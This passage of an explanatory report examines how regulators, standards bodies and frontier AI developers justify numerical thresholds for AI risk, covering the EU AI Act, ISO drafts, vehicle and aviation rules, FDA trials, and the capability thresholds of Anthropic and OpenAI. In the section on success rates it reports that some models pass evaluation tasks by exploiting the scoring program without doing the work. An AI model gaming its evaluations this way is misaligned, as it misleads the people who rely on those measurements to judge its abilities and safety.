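For moderate limits, a developer can also count an earlier model's record as prior evidence, but has to justify how much of it still applies after retraining. If the previous sign detector completed 10,000 approaches without a miss and the reviewer counts half of them, the new detector needs about 10,000 of its own instead of 15,000. If retraining has created a new weakness, such as missing signs in low sun, counting half overstates the evidence.

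## What justifications do regulators and standards accept?

Whether a regulator will accept a long test record, an expert panel's estimate or a simulation sweep as the reason for a threshold depends largely on who sets the threshold. Aviation regulators set it themselves for the whole aircraft, while most rules written specifically for machine learning let the developer set it and call for a documented reason.

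### The EU AI Act leaves the value to the developer

The EU AI Act places duties on the developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The Act sets no threshold for judging whether it is acceptable for that software to miss 2% of life-threatening calls, so the developer (the "provider" in the Act) has to set one.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the relevant duties as amended to July 2026. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

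The threshold must be set before the test, so a provider who sets a limit of 1% and then measures 2% can't simply raise the limit. But a provider could measure 2% in a private trial, write down a limit of 2.5% and then run the official test. The only obstacle to this is the requirement that the threshold suit the purpose.

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so a risk judged acceptable may still be too high. If a second automatic check would halve the missed calls, the provider would seem to need it even after judging 2% acceptable. Read literally, this duty has no exception for cost. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk through established principles such as proportionality and ALARP. Under ALARP, the provider could stop once the cost of further reduction would be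 grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the duty to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital or dispatch centre can check the declared figure, but confirming that a system reaches its declared 80% doesn't show that 80% is appropriate. The related recital, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. These two criteria are the closest the Act comes to giving reasons for a particular number. Intended purpose points towards deriving the threshold from harm, while the state of the art points towards industry consensus.

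*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that judgements about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, with guidance or involvement from regulators and input from the people affected. The final Act leaves much of this open. A provider could ask ambulance crews and patients' groups what miss rate they would tolerate, and their answers would make the 2% easier to defend.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation.

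### How robust is "as resilient as possible"?

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise the Act's robustness requirement as vague. Article 15 first requires an appropriate level of robustness, then requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. For example, a dispatch centre might be able to work safely if its software ranks 95% of calls correctly on a noisy line, while the best available software reaches 97%. An appropriate level then suggests a threshold of 95%, whereas "as resilient as possible" suggests 97%.

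Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating the second phrase as an explanation of the first, so an "appropriate" level of robustness means as resilient as possible. They add that providers may leave an acceptable residual risk, but must balance robustness against the Act's other requirements and update the level as the state of the art advances. A threshold of 97% might therefore be too low two years later, even if the harm from a missed call hasn't changed.

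Article 15 covers deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity, and requires only that systems be resilient to them. Nolte and colleagues infer that this standard is slightly lower, since providers have less control over attackers than over their own systems. If they are right, a provider needs separate thresholds for accidental noise and adversarial changes. A minimum perturbation size measured with an attack would mostly support the adversarial threshold.

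They also warn that a system can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency calls are life-threatening.

| Line | Urgent calls caught | Other calls cleared | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 45 of 50 | 940 of 950 | 98.5% | 90% |
| Noisy | 35 of 50 | 945 of 950 | 98.0% | 70% |

Noise lowers accuracy by half a point and sensitivity by 20 points. A provider who allows a drop of 2 points would pass on accuracy but fail on sensitivity, and Article 15 lets the provider choose the metric. The Act also requires "consistent" performance over the system's lifecycle without defining it. Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean low variance over time, but that would require another threshold for acceptable variance.

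The Act's lack of numbers is defensible, because no single number would suit emergency calls, exam marking and credit scoring, and the legislature could reasonably leave the details to technical standards. This defence answers the criticism of the robustness duty only if the standards supply what the Act leaves out.

### The draft standards hand the question back

A provider who follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on accuracy and robustness, among other things. Nolte and colleagues note that the original deadline was April 2025.

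The standards work is late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. An objection to how a draft handles thresholds might therefore not affect the first edition.

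Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the quality management standard as published and the risk management standard as still in development. None of the major European projects it lists has "robustness" in its title. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy document will contain requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it seems unlikely to include a miss rate for emergency calls.

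CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Providers must consider both the probability and the severity of harm, and take the state of the art into account.

The draft defines the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, which need not include the latest research. This definition gives some weight to industry consensus, but a value such as 8/255 would probably not qualify just because it is customary.

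ISO/IEC's (2025) draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. They should base the value on the task, the domain, the specific use and its context, existing knowledge, and applicable good practice. This list covers past experience, experiment and consensus fairly well, but omits expert judgement and the people at risk.

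The draft describes three quantities that can have such a threshold: the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions, the share of robustness tests that the system fails, and the estimated probability that it violates a robustness property. Developers must test each part of the intended domain against its own threshold, and test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as rain at night. They must keep checking the system against the same thresholds once it is in service.

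The ISO/IEC draft includes a method for estimating a lower bound on minimum perturbation size, but recommends using it to compare models and not as an absolute assessment in isolation. A developer who requires Δ to be at least 2 therefore gets little support from the draft, and would have to explain separately why 2 is enough for the road.

Two of the draft's rules have weaknesses. If nobody has set a threshold by the end of the planning stage, the developer must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A team whose model loses 6 points in fog could then choose a limit of 7 and pass. The draft also calls a system robust when the measured drop is below the threshold, but that rule doesn't require a confidence bound, so a poor system could pass a small test by luck.

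### Automotive standards name acceptable principles

The AI Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety rules. For cars, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any component breaking, as when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, which they can support with principles named in the standard, including GAMAB (overall at least as good as the existing system), a positive risk balance, minimum endogenous mortality and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

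The principles can give different limits. Germany has about 2,800 road deaths a year among 83 million people, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per person. If automated vehicles replaced all others, GAMAB would allow up to that rate. Minimum endogenous mortality, as railway engineers usually apply it, starts from the natural death rate in the group least likely to die, which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. It allows any one technical system a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵, on the assumption that a person may be exposed to 20 systems. This limit is more than three times as strict as GAMAB's, so a manufacturer who can choose the principle can choose the looser limit.

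ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the next step, in which the developer derives requirements for the model from the vehicle's safety requirements and argues that the evidence shows the model meets them. The justification it calls for is therefore a derivation like Pai's, starting from a value set elsewhere.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't set pass or fail values for performance. Developers can choose their own values for any reason they can defend to an independent assessor. The standard also requires indicators that show whether the safety case's argument still holds in service. If a safety case assumes that a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians and fleet data show 2%, the developer has to revisit the argument even if there have been no accidents.

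### Some regulators use a model driver

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance defines "preventable" using a model of a skilled driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds.

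Suppose the car cutting in is 36 kilometres per hour slower. The model driver closes 11.5 metres before braking and about 9.5 metres while braking, so a gap of 21 metres is enough to avoid a crash. If the driver started braking a quarter of a second later, the necessary gap would be 23.5 metres. The automated system would then be excused for a collision after a cut-in at 22 metres, which the actual model counts as preventable. The threshold is justified by human performance in a specific situation, and critics can test each part of that justification experimentally.

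The UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in 2026. The draft relies on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, again with a competent and careful human driver as the reference. The manufacturer would have to argue that the whole system is safe, because no one could write a driver model for every possible situation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The Act gives no crash rate, and the average for all human drivers would be too lenient because it includes careless ones. Suppose drivers average 3 crashes per million miles, and careless drivers account for 10% of the miles but 40% of the crashes.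 The other drivers then have 1.8 crashes in 0.9 million miles, or 2 per million, so the limit would be 2 instead of 3. Calculating such a limit requires someone to decide which drivers count as careful, which is rarely clear from crash records.

### Aviation fixes the top of the calculation

Aviation regulators limit the rate of aircraft failures according to their severity, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic ones. The second edition of EASA's guidance on machine learning (2024) builds on these limits. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The applicant carries out a safety assessment and chooses performance metrics for the learned component, since EASA does not prescribe a miss rate for it. The applicant must also explain how the metrics relate to aircraft safety.

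Applicants are therefore expected to derive the threshold from the severity of a failure. An applicant who wrote "our previous detector achieved 10%" would still have to show that 10% is low enough for this failure in this aircraft. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which would give this approach a firmer status than guidance. The standards organisation EUROCAE also has a working group on certifying neural networks (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*).

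### The FDA's performance goals

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pivotal device trials describes two kinds of numerical target. An objective performance criterion comes from solid historical data on similar devices. A performance goal is a value that the FDA considers sufficient for the comparison, and it usually has weaker data behind it because the technology is less mature. The FDA prefers that performance goals not come from the company whose device is on trial.

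In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses a learned model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a specialist, whether a patient has more than a mild form of the disease. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its decisions with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images.

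| Measure | Prespecified target | Value in the statistical test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | about 82% to 92% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | about 87% to 92% |

(The trial report gives 87.2% and 90.7%, after adjusting for the way it recruited some patients.)

The lower values matter because the trial's statistical tests used them. With 198 patients who had the disease, a measured sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to show that the true value exceeded 75%, but showing that it exceeded 85% would have required about 90%. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the specificity is above its target of 82.5%, but only that the sensitivity is above 75%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the software would miss 150 at a sensitivity of 85% and 250 at 75%.

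The choice of patients also affects the result. The software produced an answer for 819 of the 852 people whom the reading centre could grade. If 8 of the other 33 had the disease and were counted as missed, the sensitivity would be 173 of 206, or 84%. Counting them as missed is harsh if a clinic refers patients whose pictures the software can't read, but a clinic that doesn't should use the lower figure.

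Abràmoff and colleagues compare the software with ophthalmologists in earlier studies, who found between 33% and 73% of cases when they examined patients' eyes directly. This appeal to past experience supports a target above 73%, but it is no reason to choose 85% over 80%, and it provides no basis for the specificity target. The trial values also fit the comparison better than the targets do, since 75% is just above the best earlier result.

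The FDA did not require later products to meet the same targets. Its special controls for retinal diagnostic software, the conditions that every device of this type must meet, set no minimum sensitivity. Manufacturers must provide clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. They must also justify treating several images of one patient as independent, and measure how results vary with the user and the camera. A new manufacturer can cite IDx-DR's 85% sensitivity target, but must justify it for its own patients and purpose.

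The FDA lets a manufacturer get later changes to a model approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and the acceptance criteria. If a retrained version fails the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

A plan that compares each version only with the previous one would allow gradual decline, known as biocreep, so the criteria should compare against the original model or include a fixed minimum. The FDA asks for justification that the changed device remains safe and effective, so improvement on an internal benchmark isn't enough.

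### Should regulators fix a failure probability?

Levy and Perl argue that the main AI frameworks lack a measurable definition of acceptable risk, and propose that regulators supply it. A public authority would first fix the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes that the system must withstand, ε. The developer would then verify the system statistically, which does not require access to the model's weights.

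Levy and Perl divide the work because engineering can't determine δ. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility. Their proposal also makes certificates easy to challenge, because anyone with access to the system can repeat the test with the same δ and ε. Citing the legal scholar Martin Ebers, they write that providers under the AI Act now largely certify themselves.

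The verification uses a method called RoMA, which makes many random changes to an input and records the highest confidence the model gives to a wrong answer after each change. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the probability of an error. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is at most δ.

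In their example, an emergency braking system, δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. They divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate, and the numbers would be very hard to reach. With 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

sampled images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. At a million images per second, that would take about 73,000 years.

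The units also don't match, because δ is a rate per hour while gRoMA estimates a probability per changed image. A camera that takes 10 images per second produces 36,000 an hour. If every image error counted as a failure, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would give 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The regulator would have to specify how image errors become braking failures, and so would again need the whole derivation from harm.

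RoMA's accuracy is good for moderate probabilities but unproven for tiny ones. In one test on text, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the exact value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of 10⁻⁹. RoMA also samples only images that the model classifies correctly before any change, so a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in clear, unaltered images could still get a good score.

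Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, that the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and that the certificate lapses if conditions move outside ε. When the confidence values aren't normally distributed, they suggest narrowing ε to a range where the values are. This conflicts with the purpose of the first stage. If the regulator chose ε because cars encounter heavy glare, the developer can't exclude heavy glare to get normally distributed values unless the car also stops driving in it.

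These objections mostly concern the example's extreme target and the statistical tool. With δ = 10⁻³ per independent trial, a developer needs about 4,600 trials without a failure for 99% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.3 million. A regulator could therefore keep the division of labour, choose a moderate limit for a function with other safeguards, and allow a simpler test.

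The harder objection to Levy and Perl's proposal is that it doesn't say how the authority should choose δ. They call for public deliberation and point to aviation's limit as a model, but that limit rests partly on an arbitrary count of 100 failure conditions. They also admit that for tasks such as emergency triage there may be no accident record and no consensus. Making a public body answerable for the number is better than leaving it to a company that profits from a lax one, but the body would still need reasons for its choice.

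| Sector or document | Who sets the value | Justifications named in the text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Intended purpose, acceptable residual risk, state of the art |
| Draft EU risk management standard | Provider | Objective criteria, state of the art |
| Draft ISO/IEC robustness standard | Developer, before assessment | Task, domain, context, body of knowledge, good practice |
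| Cars, ISO 21448 | Manufacturer | GAMAB, positive risk balance, minimum endogenous mortality, ALARP |
| Cars, ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer | Derivation from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| Autonomous products, UL 4600 | Developer, with independent assessment | A defensible safety case, checked against service data |
| Lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 | Regulator | Collisions that a skilled driver could prevent |
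| Automated vehicles in Britain | Government principles, without a crash rate so far | Safety of careful and competent drivers |
| Aviation, EASA | Regulator for the aircraft, applicant for the model | Severity of failure and a safety assessment |
| US medical devices, FDA | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Historical data or a value the FDA considers sufficient, with clinical evidence |
| Levy and Perl's proposal | Public authority | Public deliberation on acceptable failure |

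## How do developers of the most capable AI models set their thresholds?

Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, choose most of their thresholds themselves and rarely state them as probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a major cyberattack. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training.

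A developer can forecast training compute before training starts and test the model's capabilities afterwards. Risk is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on how many people want to attack and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute to select models for closer examination, and capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards. They consider risk the ideal measure, but think estimates of it are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions.

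### From an acceptable risk to a capability

Risk thresholds let a company compare dangers in the same unit. Without them, it may unknowingly set its cyber and biological capability thresholds at very different levels of risk. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for the company to assess a risk first and then declare it acceptable, and leaves engineers free to choose the safeguards.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst events are rare. A strict limit also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors judge each step of an attack. Another objection is that setting the limit means deciding how much a human life or a scientific advance is worth. Koessler and colleagues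 reply that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model.

They propose that a company first define the acceptable risk, then model the paths from the AI system to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Suppose that 50 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, for 0.0005 expected successes a year. If the developer may add at most 0.001 expected successes a year, a model that all the groups can use may triple their chances. With 500 groups, it may raise their chances by only a fifth. With 50 groups and safeguards that keep nine in ten of them from using the model, it may multiply the chances of the remaining groups by 21. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on a guess about the number of groups and on how well the safeguards work.

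Because of such guesses, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its risk estimate, either because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it restores some of the discretion that the risk threshold was meant to remove. The company should at least have to publish its reasons for overriding the estimate.

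Other industries offer little guidance on how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a 100,000-fold range. Most regulators seem to have copied their values from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit for AI.

### The compute lines in law

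The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier models also uses the 10²⁶ figure.

A common approximation of the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 8 trillion tokens and 1.08 × 10²⁵ to train on 9 trillion. Only the second exceeds the European threshold, though the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

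The European Commission explained in 2023 that a threshold of 10²⁵ captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini, whose abilities were not understood well enough. This reasoning relies on past experience, but the threshold marks the limit of familiar models rather than the point where harm begins. The US order gives no reason for 10²⁶. Published estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the US threshold excluded it and would have applied only to larger successors.

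A weak justification may be enough for a threshold that only selects models for closer scrutiny. A model that crosses the EU threshold faces evaluations and reporting duties rather than a ban, and its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, developers can match a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train with about 4 × 10²³ operations three years later. The Commission can change the figure, but it would have to keep doing so.

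### Two levels for chemical and biological weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets two capability thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. This means that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

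Both definitions come from expert judgement about who might attack and what currently stops them. The higher level has a useful fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so small improvements from one model to the next add up instead of escaping notice. But neither definition specifies how much help counts as "significant".

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives a numerical threshold. In an uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group could use the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Outside graders scored the plans.

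| Group | Mean score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and thought that 5 times or more would add significant risk. It derived both figures from potential harm, using a simplified risk model with expert estimates as inputs. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

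That caution was reasonable. Using the extremes of the two ranges, the ratio for Opus 4 could be anything from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12), which includes both limits. No model could have reached the upper limit of 5, because the control score was 25% and even a perfect plan would score only 4 times that. The trial also measured written plans, so it didn't show how many participants could have carried them out in a laboratory.

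### Twice the usual rate of progress

Anthropic also has a threshold for the automation of AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the baseline rate, and that automation plausibly caused much of the increase. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

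Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so meeting the threshold requires an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which means researchers must make three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year, rather than the two that "double" suggests.

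Anthropic says the ability to automate research matters because it could quickly bring on all the other dangers its policy covers. It gives no reason for choosing a factor of 2 over 1.5 or 3.

The definition has also changed twice since February 2026. Anthropic first wrote of compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers could take this to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified a doubling of progress in overall capabilities. In July it excluded cases where AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because the trend might simply continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

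Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, compares two versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the 2 November version, the company warned that it might be close to the threshold, and in the 10 November version it treated the threshold as met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the later filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the later filing, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

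As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. A threshold based on expectations gives people time to prepare, but outsiders can't check it by testing a model. They would need Anthropic's forecast, the data behind it and a record of how its earlier forecasts turned out.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the announcement. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by an editor, they condemn the race towards AI that can build itself. They object to the research, so their criticism would apply whether the threshold were 1.5, 2 or 3.

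### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

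In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the company concluded after further evaluations that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. Taking precautions when a level cannot be ruled out is a different decision rule from taking them only when a model is found to have reached it. The first is like accepting a pedestrian detector only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is low enough, and the second is like accepting it unless the lower bound is too high. The first rule is safer for a dangerous ability because it triggers precautions while the evidence is still weak.

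The description of what Astra can do is looser than the definition. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. The definition requires flaws of all severity levels, in systems that are critical as well as hardened. Glaese may have been speaking plainly to reporters. But neither version specifies how many systems count as "many", so two evaluators who saw a model break into 8 of 20 hardened systems could disagree about its level.

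The justification again comes from expert judgement about threats. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI reasons that a model able to attack any software could let a single actor cause a catastrophe through military or industrial systems, but the framework gives no probability for this. Koessler and colleagues had already found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was.

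OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the release has much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The safety of the release therefore depends on a second threshold, for how well those protections must work.

### How often must a model succeed?

A capability threshold also has to specify how reliably a model must do something before it counts as able to do it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much this matters. It records how long skilled people need for each of many tasks and fits a curve to a model's success rate:

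Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and k measures how fast success declines as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 3 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the logistic curve relating success rate to the logarithm of task length has a slope k of ln 4 / ln(16/3), or about 0.83, and the horizon for any other success rate can be calculated from that curve.

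| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 85 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

Only the middle two rows reflect METR's figures. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the last two rows extend the curve to success rates that are hard to measure. Still, if a regulator set a threshold at "tasks of eight hours", this model would exceed it at a 50% success rate and fall well short at 80%.

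METR prefers a 50% success rate because that point on the curve changes least when the mix of tasks changes. This is a good statistical reason, but it has little to do with danger. An attacker who can easily retry, and can tell when an attack has worked, needs only a modest success rate. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. A threshold for misuse should therefore probably use a rate below 50%. A company that wants to hand its safety checks to a model should look at 99%, because the company may not notice the model's failures.

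Cheating makes an even larger difference. Some models pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it, without doing the work. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours under the strictest way of counting such runs and over 270 hours under the most lenient. If horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether people can rely on the model, but it may understate a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. An evaluator could test this by rerunning those tasks with the shortcut closed.

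### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained more numbers than its successors. It required tests that left a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between a model and the next danger level. In October 2024 the company dropped this figure because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. It also replaced fixed tests, which could miss new risks or raise needless alarms, with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

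The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. The May 2025 version let the company deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

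Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will at least match them. The company also says it may pause in other circumstances. When it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision.

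Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* magazine that he worried about losing thresholds that act as tripwires, because danger could then grow gradually without any single moment that raises alarm. Koessler and colleagues had described a related problem two years earlier. If each company measures its risk against what it expects competitors to release, all of them may behave recklessly because each expects the others to. Anthropic's reply, that a lone pause could make the world less safe, may be correct, but it makes the meaning of a threshold depend on competitors' conduct. The company has to judge that conduct for itself, and it has a commercial interest in judging it pessimistically.

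The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some recent targets are easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported in October that an automated system had met the goal, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The justification is past experience, with the outside participants as the reference system. They are a good reference for amateur attackers, but the bounties don't measure the skill of state-backed teams, which are Anthropic's longer-term worry in the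 roadmap.

### When thresholds conflict

A model can pass one of these thresholds and fail another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a "threshold-comparator" pattern in which the developer first links each threshold to something measurable. The developer then combines the results using a rule that must be declared beforehand, and analyzes uncertainty and how the measurements are correlated. The ranking of the thresholds must be consistent with a policy or regulation.

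Suppose a model has the following results.

| Threshold | Limit | Result | Result ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 |
| Success on hacking exercises | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Added risk per year | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

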